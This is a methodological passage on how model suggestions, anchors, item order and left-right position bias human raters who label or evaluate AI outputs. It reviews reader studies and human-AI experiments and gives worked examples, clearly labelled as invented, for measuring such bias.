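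### How a circular reference inflates the results

In a hypothetical study, a model and several raters judge whether each of 100 physics explanations contains an error. The model is right on 70, and each rater working alone is right on 80, with all mistakes independent of one another. A rater and the model will then agree on 62 explanations (both right on 56 and both wrong on 6) and disagree on 38.

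If raters see the model's verdict first, they may defer to it in some of those 38 cases. The table shows the results if they defer in none, half or all of them. It also includes a second model, which is right on 75 explanations and whose verdicts nobody sees. The reference is one rater's labels.

| Invented results | Raters never give way | Half the time | Always |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real accuracy of the raters' labels | 80% | 75% | 70% |
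| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 73% | 100% |
| Measured accuracy of the first model (really 70%) | 62% | 81% | 100% |
| Measured accuracy of the second model (really 75%) | 65% | 62.5% | 60% |

When raters defer to the model's answer half the time, their labels get worse even though both measures a team would normally report improve. Raters agree with each other more often, and the first model's score rises by 19 points, so the worse model appears to be far ahead of the better one.

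A majority vote makes the problem worse. When the first model is wrong, each rater in the middle column has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong verdict, so a majority of five raters will give it 68% of the time.

Using labels made with one model's help to test a different model is also risky. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, but matched people's with an F1 of 0.44. Labels that people had corrected from GPT-4's suggestions would therefore probably inflate Llama's score too.

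A labelling project can use a model without showing raters its answers. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe a project at the language-learning company Duolingo in which raters decided what a short sentence implies about its speaker, for instance that the person is an adult or a vegetarian. Raters judged the sentences before anyone considered a model's output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the model disagreed with the rater, along with a random sample, and kept the rater's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The random sample matters because a review of disagreements alone can only move labels towards the model. The model still had some influence, since the team had used GPT-4o to help develop its labelling guidelines.

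### Checking a model that is usually right

Sometimes raters have to check whether the model is right when they already know that it usually is. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this situation.

In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They recorded a guess and a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat, and could then revise their answer. A model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read two model-written arguments before the chat, one for each option.

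People's accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the model's direct answers. Those who read both arguments got 73% right and the others 69%, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. The arguments did make people more cautious. Those who read them roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's answer, while the others raised theirs about fivefold.

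When the model was wrong, this caution made people who had read both arguments clearly more accurate. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. On average, the same people gave probabilities slightly further from the truth, probably because they put less trust in a model that was usually right. A team might accept this lower average accuracy if missing an error is much worse than doubting a correct answer.

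In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave another probability, and then did about 20 minutes of online research before giving a final one. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help. People who had it got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those without it.

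Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong. This happened even in the second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong answer to a legal question may contain several true statements about the law, and a person who looks them up will confirm them.

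It is less clear that seeing the answer first caused these errors, because everyone in the main experiment saw it before doing the research. The closest comparison is a separate group of ten people who did the research without AI. They also averaged 73%, with individual scores from 50% to 90%. A better test would randomly assign half the participants to do their research before seeing the answer.

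These participants had all recorded a first judgment, but they knew so little about the subjects that their judgments were not much better than chance. Judging first can't protect raters from being swayed by the model's answer when they have no real basis for a judgment.

Both experiments also show why a team should compare the pair's performance with the model's alone. An improvement from 55% to 71% with the model's help still falls short of the 75% the model would have scored by itself. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

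### Reader studies in medicine

Radiologists have their own names for these procedures. In independent reading, they interpret a scan without software. In sequential or second-reader mode, they see the software's marks after a first reading, and in concurrent mode they see them from the start.

Reader studies often use a crossed design, in which every reader interprets every case both with and without the software. The US Food and Drug Administration calls this design "multi-reader multi-case" in its guidance on computer-assisted detection, revised in 2022. Readers may remember a case when they see it again, so researchers leave a washout period between the two readings.

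In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, readers watched videos of patients' small bowels without AI, then watched them again in random order with AI between a few weeks and a few months later. Two experts who had each read more than 2,000 such videos provided the reference, which is a good safeguard against circular labels. However, the AI always came second, so practice or memory may account for part of any improvement. Shuffling the videos doesn't fix this, but counterbalancing the order of the two conditions would have helped.

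Differences in design can make results hard to compare. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, radiologists' scores were about equally consistent with and without AI. An earlier study by Winkel and colleagues of the same software found that AI increased agreement between readers. That study had a washout period, used a different version of the scoring system, and measured agreement between readers instead of each reader's own consistency. Any of these could explain the different results.

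Another crossed study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without the AI. The table covers scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers | Rated the scan unremarkable without AI | With a false mark from the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
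| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 (60%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 (63%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |

Experience seems to have protected these readers from a misleading suggestion, although it did not protect the judges in the sentencing experiment. However, the study had only nine readers, so each row probably describes about three people. The 360 readings are also not independent, so the analysis has to treat both the readers and the cases as samples.

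### Who should judge first?

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) compared concurrent and sequential reading directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own findings. The AI gave a confidence for each finding and displayed a red flag if this was 60% or more. The reference was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, who had labelled the images independently.

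Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who made their own judgment first. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent and easy to rule out. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the output from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

Comparing findings just above and just below the 60% threshold gives a sharper test, because the AI is about equally confident in both groups but flags only those above the threshold.

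| Share of findings that radiologists reported | AI confidence 55% to 59%, no flag | AI confidence 60% to 65%, flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the AI from the start | 20% | 48% |
| Judged first | 25% | 40% |

The jump at the threshold was 28 points for radiologists who saw the flag from the start and 15 points for the other group, so the flag seems to have influenced the first group more.

Radiologists who saw the AI's output early were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable reference labels, the first group was right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for the second group. When the AI was wrong, the first group was right 62% of the time and the second group 66%. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy at 91% and 90%. There were too few radiologists to be confident in any of these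 differences in accuracy. Radiologists in the first group also agreed with each other more, as one would expect if they were all moving towards the same suggestions.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison with 70 doctors and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. The doctors read written descriptions of patients, listed possible diagnoses, and chose a final diagnosis and next steps. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82% after seeing it, a difference of 3 points (95% interval about −2 to 8). On final diagnoses and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval about 1 to 16). The researchers describe the trial as exploratory, but its results don't support the idea that judging first always leads to better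 decisions.

It also revealed an unexpected problem with judging first. Doctors in that group pasted their own assessment into the system along with the case, which apparently influenced the AI's analysis, though it was meant to be independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. A team can prevent this by generating and saving the model's answers before the raters start.

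### The costs of judging first

One objection to judging first is that it takes longer. The evidence for this is mixed:

- In the X-ray experiment, the average time per image was 191 seconds for radiologists who judged first and 189 for the others, but the times varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.
- In the trial by Everett and colleagues, judging first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when the AI went first. This difference became significant only when the researchers left out six people who had not followed the instructions.
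- In a meta-analysis of studies on lung nodules, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, second-reader mode added about 78 seconds per case, and concurrent mode saved about 11. Neither change was statistically significant.

Showing the AI's output from the start doesn't reliably save time either. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI cut the median reading time from 6 seconds to 3 without significantly changing diagnostic accuracy. But in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, AI increased both readers' times, from 107 to 122 seconds and from 89 to 103. A team should time a pilot of its own task before rejecting judge-first as too slow.

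The other objection is that people who have committed to an answer may refuse to change it. The evidence for this is stronger. The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

These radiologists probably should have revised their answers more often. The AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%, and the two disagreed on 11%. Because exactly one side is right in any disagreement about whether a finding is present, the AI must have been right in about 68% of disagreements to finish 4 points ahead. Pride in their first answers may not be the only reason they ignored it. Many spent little time on the AI's output, and they found it useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

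The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues were much more willing to revise. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for final diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Their system listed the points of agreement and disagreement and commented on each diagnosis, whereas the radiologists had to go back through 33 findings on their own. This may explain the difference, though the two tasks differ in many other ways. If so, a team could reduce entrenchment by showing raters where they and the model disagree.

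Entrenchment, a rater's reluctance to change their first answer, matters only if the team uses the final answers. If the team wants reference labels for testing the model, it needs the first answers.

A rater's revised answer also benefits from a second look at the item. To measure how much of an improvement comes from the model, the team can ask some raters to look again without seeing the model's answer.

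### Choosing a procedure by purpose

The team should choose according to what it will use the answers for:

- **Measuring the model.** Raters should never see the model's answers, or the team should use only first answers that it collected before revealing any. If independent labels for every item would cost too much, it is better to label a random sample independently and test the model on that sample than to test it on a large set of corrected suggestions.
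- **Measuring the person.** Raters should work alone, and the correct answers should come from other people or from a test. To learn how much the model helps, the team can use a crossed design in which half the raters start with the model and half without it.
- **Measuring how well the two work together.** The study should use the same procedure that people will use in practice, since results from one may not hold for another. The team should compare the pair with the person alone and with the model alone, and report results separately for items on which the model is wrong. There have to be enough of those items to give a useful estimate.
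- **Choosing a procedure for a new tool.** The team should randomly assign people to judge-first or answer-first and compare their final answers. If missed errors are especially costly, a version with arguments for both answers is worth including.
- **Producing training labels cheaply.** Pre-filled answers may be acceptable, but the team should have separate raters label a random sample without suggestions. Comparing the two sets of labels for those items shows how far the suggestions are shifting people's answers. The team should also time both procedures, because corrections may not be faster.

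A team with several of these aims and only one group of raters should use judge-first. It should save the model's answers in advance, prevent raters from overwriting their first answers, and analyse the first and final answers separately.

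## Reducing bias while people are judging

Once raters have started work, a study team can still warn them, slow them down, make them answer a question before continuing, or change which item comes next. The team could also pay raters for accuracy, but the bonus in the greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues made no meaningful difference.

Several of these interventions make raters accept fewer wrong answers from a model. This isn't enough to show that they reduce bias, because a rater who rejected everything would accept no wrong answers. The team also has to check how often raters accept the model's correct answers.

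| When the model is wrong | When the model is right | Likely effect of the intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters accept fewer answers | They accept as many as before | Less bias |
| Raters accept fewer answers | They accept fewer here too | Less trust in every answer |
| Raters accept as many as before | They accept as many as before | None, except perhaps a delay |

For a numerical anchor, the team needs a comparison group that saw no number. If, after the intervention, raters who saw a high number give lower estimates than that group, they have overcorrected.

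### Warnings and training

A rater can correct for anchoring only if she knows the direction and size of the shift in her judgment, and she can't learn either from a warning. If the selective accessibility account is right, the anchor has already affected which facts come to mind, and she mistakes those facts for independent reasons.

Timothy Wilson and colleagues reported in 1996 that people had trouble avoiding anchoring even after being warned about it. UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI Assisted Decisions* (2026), an article for interface designers, likewise says that training people to trust their own judgment won't overcome an AI recommendation that stays on the screen. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, add that a warning can become an anchor. For example, the warning "raters tend to score 2 points too high" may lead some raters to subtract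 2 from scores that were fine.

Training raters beforehand may be less useful than helping them while they judge. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research on medical diagnosis in which interventions during a decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about biases beforehand did. A vague reminder that "the model may be wrong" doesn't help raters tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, so it is more likely to lower their trust in both.

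### Arguing against the first answer

If an anchor brings supporting facts to mind, asking people for opposing facts should weaken its effect. In an experiment that Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer published in 2000, car experts valued a used car after hearing someone else's estimate. That estimate influenced them less if they first had to give reasons it might be wrong.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with language models. In the experiment, 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

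Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental effort, but people considered the "what if" exercise more helpful. Asking raters which prompt they like is therefore a poor way to choose between prompts. The researchers conclude that combining the two exercises may be useless or even harmful.

Looking for assumptions isn't quite the same as arguing that an answer is wrong, and the evidence that arguing against an answer helps in AI-assisted work is weaker than it may seem. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants had to request the AI's answer, wait for it, or decide before seeing it. Ghosh and colleagues incorrectly describe these participants as having to consider why the AI might be wrong.

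The main risk of asking raters to argue against their own judgment is that they abandon a correct answer. Similarly, the two-sided arguments in the study by Recchia and colleagues made people more cautious about a model that was usually right. When raters give a score, a team can ask them for one reason it might be too high and one reason it might be too low, which at least doesn't push every rater in the same direction.

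### More time for each item

If people adjust away from an anchor gradually, more time should let them adjust further. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* disputes that explanation of anchoring, but extra time could help for other reasons.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. The participants practised on 15 students and learned the correct answers, then judged 36 more while seeing a model's predictions. The researchers told them the model was 85% accurate, which was true for the practice students, but its accuracy on the full set of test students was 66.5%. The researchers also reversed eight of its correct predictions, so only 58% of the predictions people saw in the main task were right.

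Participants completed four blocks of the task in random order, each with a different time limit per student: 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. They couldn't move on early. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds. They rejected only about 10% of the other predictions, however long they had, so extra time didn't make them distrust the model in general.

However, the model was also wrong on seven of the 28 predictions that the researchers had left unchanged. Even if people rejected only wrong predictions among those 28, they still accepted about 60% of the model's own errors. Extra time helped people catch planted errors, where the facts tended to contradict the prediction, but did not noticeably help them catch the model's own. The experiment also had no group working without the model at each speed, so it cannot rule out that people simply predict better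 when they have time to read ten facts.

Agreement with a model is an imperfect measure of anchoring, because a person who follows Bayes' rule also gives weight to the model's answer. Rastogi and colleagues describe a person's odds as a product of three ratios, each raised to an exponent. The ratios represent the facts of the case, the model's answer and the person's earlier beliefs. A person follows Bayes' rule if all the exponents are 1, and is anchored if the exponent on the model's answer is above 1.

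Suppose the facts and a rater's earlier beliefs give odds of 4 to 1 that a student will pass, but the model predicts a fail. If the rater knows that the model is right 66.5% of the time, Bayes' rule gives odds of 4 × (0.335/0.665) = 2.0, and she should stick with "pass". If she believes the researchers' figure of 85%, the odds are 4 × (0.15/0.85) = 0.7, and she should switch to "fail". An anchored rater who knew the true accuracy would need an exponent of about 2.5 on the 0.335/0.665 term to reach the same odds. The inflated figure could therefore make a rational rater look strongly anchored.

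People heard the same inflated accuracy figure regardless of how much time they had, so it can't explain why they rejected more reversed predictions when they had more time. But it may explain much of their agreement with the model, and a study team can avoid this effect by not quoting an inflated accuracy.

The second experiment, with 479 people, gave less reason to rely on time alone. The researchers gave participants some facts that the model didn't have, then tried several ways of dividing up the time. The table shows how often people were right when the model was wrong and had low confidence.

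| Time per student | Correct when the model was wrong and unsure | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 seconds, no model | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| 17.5 seconds for everything | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| 25 seconds if the model was unsure, 10 if it was confident | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the model's confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 43.8% | 61.9% |

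In the first experiment, each extra second raised the rejection of reversed predictions by about one percentage point. At that rate, going from 17.5 to 25 seconds should have added about 7 points, but it added only 1. Adding the confidence label did improve accuracy, but it recovered only about a quarter of what people had lost by seeing the model's answer. No group saw the label with equal time for every student, so the label might have worked just as well without the extra seconds.

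Varying the time without explaining why may also have lowered people's trust in the model even when it was confident. People in that group agreed with its confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the groups with constant or random times. The researchers suspect that spending longer on the model's weakest predictions made it seem worse than it was.

### Prompts that force deliberation

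A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts an automatic response and makes a person think before continuing. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements with explanations, but on a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with or without a note about its confidence. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

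| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Immediate suggestion | Forced deliberation | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forced deliberation reduced over-reliance by 16 points and raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it must have fallen on the meals where the AI was right. The published averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67% on those meals. This is a rough calculation, because the averages come from separate statistical models, but it suggests that part of the effect came from people trusting all the AI's suggestions less.

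The three forcing steps didn't differ detectably from one another. One of them, a 30-second wait, requires no reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that people have to commit to an answer to benefit. People also rated the system as more complex with these steps, at 2.95 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.64 when the suggestion appeared immediately.

The researchers conclude that forced deliberation mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work (a trait called need for cognition), but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share who found the right ingredient to remove rose from 8% to 29% among people high in this trait and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The gap was clearer when people also had to choose the best replacement. Accuracy on that task rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second.

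The benefit may not carry over to harder decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A pause helps little if the rater has no practical way to check the answer. In the physics study, showing the relevant equation beside each explanation might help more than a longer delay.

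### Telling raters whether an anchor is reasonable

Another approach is to give people a second opinion on the anchor. *Overcoming Anchoring Bias* (Haag, Stingl et al., 2023) asked people to estimate the market value of used cars from real listings. Some saw a traffic light based on a model's estimate. It was green if the asking price was within 10% of that estimate, yellow if it was within 20%, and red otherwise. Others saw a SHAP explanation of how each feature affected the model's estimate, or both aids.

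The researchers conclude that the traffic light, alone or with the explanation, reduced the influence of unfair prices, but their regression shows no clear effect when the light was red. When it was green, people's estimates were 35% closer to the asking price than those of people without help, and 49% closer if they also saw the explanation. When it was red, the summed coefficients put estimates only €459 further from the asking price with the light alone, and €114 further with both aids. The standard errors of these shifts are over €800, and the average distance without help was about €5,300. The explanation had no detectable effect by itself.

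The traffic light therefore mostly drew people towards prices it marked as fair. This is reasonable if the light is accurate, but it replaces some reliance on the seller with reliance on a model. Neither aid significantly reduced the average error of people's estimates. A study team that uses a second model to flag doubtful answers should check whether raters become less careful with unflagged answers.

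### Breaks, neutral items and a planned next item

A short break within a session may help for the same reasons as a washout period, but it probably won't change a standard that the rater has already settled on. Two of the scatterplot studies by Calero Valdez and colleagues included a filler task, but every participant did it, so the results don't show whether it helped. Echterhoff and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Huang and colleagues in which alternating types of stimulus reduced bias between successive judgments of attractiveness. Alternating isn't possible if all the items are explanations in the same format.

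Putting the same sort of neutral item before every scored item makes its influence equal for all of them, but doesn't remove it. In the scatterplot regression, a plot with a distance of 2 adds 0.073 × 2 = 0.15 points to the next rating. If such a plot came before every scored plot, all the scores would rise by 0.15 and the differences between them would stay the same. But raters would then spend half their work on neutral plots. Because the previous plot had so little influence in that study, the team would gain far more precision by collecting twice as many real ratings in separate random orders.

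A more ambitious idea is to choose each item to offset the ones before it. Echterhoff and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a person's next decision from their earlier ones, and a second algorithm to limit the influence of those earlier decisions by choosing which item came next. They tested two versions of the second algorithm with crowdworkers, who read product reviews and said whether they were interested in each product. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the reviewer's star rating.

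Both versions of the algorithm raised agreement with the star ratings by about 7 percentage points compared with random order. Simply alternating strong and weak products raised it by 3 points. To measure bias, the researchers correlated each decision with the number of decisions since the person's last "yes". The correlation was −0.22 in random order, −0.20 with simple alternation, and −0.19 and −0.15 with the two versions of the algorithm.

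These results are hard to interpret. A reviewer's star rating can't serve as the correct answer to whether someone else is interested in a product, since a person can have no use for a book the reviewer loved. The correlation would also be negative even if earlier decisions had no influence. Suppose one person is interested in 10% of products and another in 60%, and both ignore the order. Most of the long runs of "no" come from the first person, who will probably say "no" again. Alternating strong and weak products weakens the correlation even if nobody judges any product differently, because it places popular products after runs of rejections.

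Planned sequences have a more serious drawback when the goal is to compare models. If the algorithm predicts that model A's explanations will be good, it will tend to show them after bad ones, so any contrast effect will favour A throughout the study. Separate random orders prevent this. Adaptive ordering makes more sense when one person makes many final decisions that won't be averaged with other people's.

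### Showing raters where they have looked

When raters explore a tool freely, bias can appear in what they inspect before it appears in their answers. Emily Wall and colleagues developed metrics that detect this bias from a log of clicks and other actions. Each metric compares a person's behaviour with an expected pattern, and the tool can display the difference while the person is working.

*Left, Right, and Gender* (Wall, Narechania et al., 2021) used two of these metrics, both running from 0 (no bias) to 1 (high bias). The data point distribution measures how evenly a person divides their attention among the points in a chart. The attribute distribution measures whether the points they inspect resemble the whole dataset in attributes such as age or experience.

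A simple example is coverage, the number of different items a person has opened. Suppose a rater clicks 20 times on a dashboard of 20 physics explanations but opens only 8 different ones. If each click were equally likely to land on any explanation, the chance of missing a particular one would be 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, so the rater would open about 20 × 0.64 = 12.8 different ones on average. One way to score the shortfall is 1 − 8/12.8 = 0.38, which looks like a substantial bias.

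People don't click at random, though. In *A Markov Model of Users' Interactive Behavior in Scatterplots*, Wall, Arcalgud and colleagues logged 13 people as they sorted 100 basketball players by position. About half the time, a person's next interaction was with the same player, compared with the 1% expected if every player were equally likely. When people moved to another player, they stayed in the same quarter of the plot 75% of the time.

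If each click after the first has a 50% chance of repeating the one before it, and the other clicks are random, the expected number of different explanations in this example falls from 12.8 to about 8.6. The rater's score drops from 0.38 to 0.06, so most of the apparent bias came from assuming that people click at random. Allowing for people's tendency to stay nearby could lower the score further.

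A better baseline isn't easy to find. The researchers anchored one group of participants on the players' size and the other on their role in the team, then treated the behaviour both groups shared as unbiased, so any bias common to both would be counted as unbiased too. They also doubt that their figures apply to other tasks, and recommend a pilot with the same tool and instructions. They warn against building a complicated baseline that fits only one experiment.

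It is also unclear whether seeing these patterns changes people's decisions. In the 2021 experiment, which used the equal-probability baseline, participants chose 10 of 180 fictitious politicians to review public opinion on an abortion law, and 10 of 180 films to represent a collection. While people were choosing, one version of the tool coloured points a darker blue the more often they had visited them, and showed a panel comparing their interactions with the whole dataset. A second version showed this information only after they had chosen, a third showed it both during and after, and a fourth never showed it.

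The results on decisions were inconclusive. There was mixed evidence that the display made people more aware of possible biases, particularly when it appeared after they had chosen. The researchers also suggest that this awareness can strengthen deliberate preferences. For instance, someone who wants more women on the committee may choose even more women after noticing that she has mostly inspected men.

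The display can also flag behaviour that isn't a mistake. About 32% of the politicians were women, so a person who paid equal attention to men and women would appear biased. The tool can't distinguish unfairness from an attempt to be fair.

A study team can avoid this problem by showing a plain count, such as "2 of 10 electricity explanations opened", and letting the rater decide whether that is enough. If an overall score is meaningful only when the rater has read everything, the team can hide the scoring page until the rater has opened every explanation.

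## Measuring bias in the collected judgments

Some bias will remain whatever a study team does while raters are working. The team can estimate its size from the judgments if the software recorded what each rater saw, in what order and when. Every method can also show bias where there is none, because ordinary differences between raters or items can produce the same pattern as influence from what a rater saw earlier.

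### Giving raters different anchors

To measure the pull of an anchor, the team randomly assigns raters to see a high or a low number before they judge the same item. It then calculates the anchoring index:

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the choice of anchor made no difference. An index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors, and a negative index indicates contrast.

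In an invented example, raters estimate what percentage of a model's physics answers are correct. Half first say whether the figure is above or below 20, and the other half whether it is above or below 80. The two groups' median estimates are 42 and 60, so the anchoring index is (60 − 42)/(80 − 20) = 0.30.

A control group that sees no number shows how much each anchor shifted the estimates. Suppose the median estimate is 42 among people shown an anchor of 20, 60 among those shown an anchor of 80, and 55 in the control group. The low anchor then moved the median by 13 points out of a possible 35 (0.37), and the high anchor moved it by 5 out of 25 (0.20). If the control group's median had been 42, the high anchor would have caused the whole difference between the two anchored groups. Measuring the effects separately matters when only one of the anchors would appear in practice, such as a flattering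 average in the instructions.

A control group also helps the team choose its anchors. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman set them at the 15th and 85th percentiles of the estimates from an unanchored group. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a similar rule, with anchors one standard deviation above and below the unanchored group's mean. Without such a rule, indices from different studies are hard to compare, because doubling the distance between the anchors may hardly change the medians and so cut the index by about half.

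Jacowitz and Kahneman also convert each anchored estimate into a percentile of the unanchored estimates. If 42 is at the 31st percentile and 60 at the 62nd (also invented figures), the anchors moved the typical rater by 31 percentile points. The team can average this figure with results from questions about prices or reading times, which it couldn't do with the raw estimates.

The same design works for charts. Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair, in *Studying Biases in Visualization Research*, suggest telling people that the correlation between height and weight is 0.95 or 0.05, then asking them to estimate the correlation in a scatterplot where it is 0.4.

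A high anchoring index can be misleading if raters took the number as a hint, which is less likely if they watched the software draw it at random. Comparisons with the control group can also be misleading, because its raters saw no number and also skipped the "higher or lower" question. Answering that question may have made the other raters think harder. Giving the control group a warm-up question without a number reduces this problem.

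Medians from small groups also vary by chance. The team can get a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling its raters with replacement and recalculating the index each time. Mussweiler and colleagues say that 20 participants are enough for a classroom demonstration in which each person sees both high and low anchors, on different questions. A sample that small can show that anchoring exists but will rarely estimate its size precisely.

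### Swapping the sides

If each system appears on the left in half the side-by-side comparisons, the team can measure how much raters favour one side. It needs to know which side each answer was on and which one the rater chose. Two calculations then separate the systems from the sides:

balanced win rate = (win rate on the left + win rate on the right) / 2

position effect = (win rate on the left − win rate on the right) / 2

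Suppose system X wins 58% of comparisons when it is on the left and 46% when it is on the right. Its balanced win rate is 52%. Compared with a neutral position, being on the left raises its win rate by 6 points, and being on the right lowers it by the same amount.

With 400 independent comparisons for each side, both figures have a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points. Raters therefore clearly favour the left, but X may be no better than its rival, since the interval for its balanced win rate (48.6% to 55.4%) includes 50%. If X had always been on the left, the team would have reported a clear win for X.

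The test assumes that the same pairs of answers appear in both left-right orders. If X's best answers are on the left more often, the calculation will show a position effect even if raters ignore position. The team can prevent this by showing each order of every pair to half the raters.

A small average position effect may also come from a few careless raters. If 12% of raters always press the left button and the rest ignore position, X could still be chosen 58% of the time when it is on the left and 46% when it is on the right. Calculating the effect for each rater shows whether it is widespread or limited to a few.

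Careless raters also pull the balanced win rate towards 50%. Suppose attentive raters prefer X 80% of the time, but 40% of all raters always press left. X then wins 88% of comparisons when it is on the left and 48% when it is on the right, for a balanced rate of 68%. Swapping the sides removes the advantage of being on the left, but the balanced rate is still lower than the 80% among attentive raters.

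Another check is to show raters some pairs twice, with the sides swapped, without telling them. In an invented set of 100 repeated pairs, raters choose the same answer both times in 70, the left side both times in 21, and the right side both times in 9. Guessing would split the last 30 pairs evenly between left and right. Instead, there are 12 more left pairs than right pairs, so raters chose the left in 112 of 200 comparisons, or 56%, again 6 points above an even split.

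### Measuring the effect of the previous item

A lagged regression can measure the effect of the previous item if the data include several ratings of every item, from raters who each saw the items in their own random order. A simple version is:

score = item effect + rater effect + b × previous item's quality + c × position + error

The item effect accounts for some explanations being better than others, and the rater effect accounts for some people being more generous. Quality is the average score that other raters gave the previous item, minus the average for all items. A positive b means assimilation and a negative b means contrast.

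Suppose a team finds that b is 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.16, and that position has no effect (these figures are invented). If a generous rater would normally give an explanation a 5.0, the model predicts a 5.2 when the previous explanation was 2 points better than average and a 4.8 when it was 2 points worse. This difference of 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.64, is easier to interpret than the coefficient.

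If every rater saw the items in the same order, the team can't fit this model. Explanation twelve would always follow explanation eleven, so the team couldn't separate the quality of twelve from the influence of eleven on its rating. To avoid this problem, Mathur and colleagues replaced the item effect with a reference score for each item, but then any error in the reference score can look like an order effect.

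The formula above uses the previous item as the predictor, but Mathur and colleagues also used the rater's previous response. That response reflects the rater's habits and mood as well as the item's quality. For example, if one rater gives only 5s and 6s, another gives only 2s and 3s, and both ignore the order, a high score is followed by another high score because both usually come from the same generous rater. In a regression that pools the two raters, each extra point on one score would appear to add 0.9 points to the next. *Individual difference in serial dependence results from opposite influences* describes this false effect in experiments on vision. The effect can also occur within one rater whose leanings change between blocks.

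Subtracting each rater's average from their scores removes most of the problem but introduces a smaller, negative bias, because if one score is above a rater's average, their other scores must on average be slightly below it. With 30 unrelated scores per rater, the regression will tend to give a coefficient of about −0.03. This looks like contrast and is as large as the positive effect Mathur and colleagues found among good translation raters.

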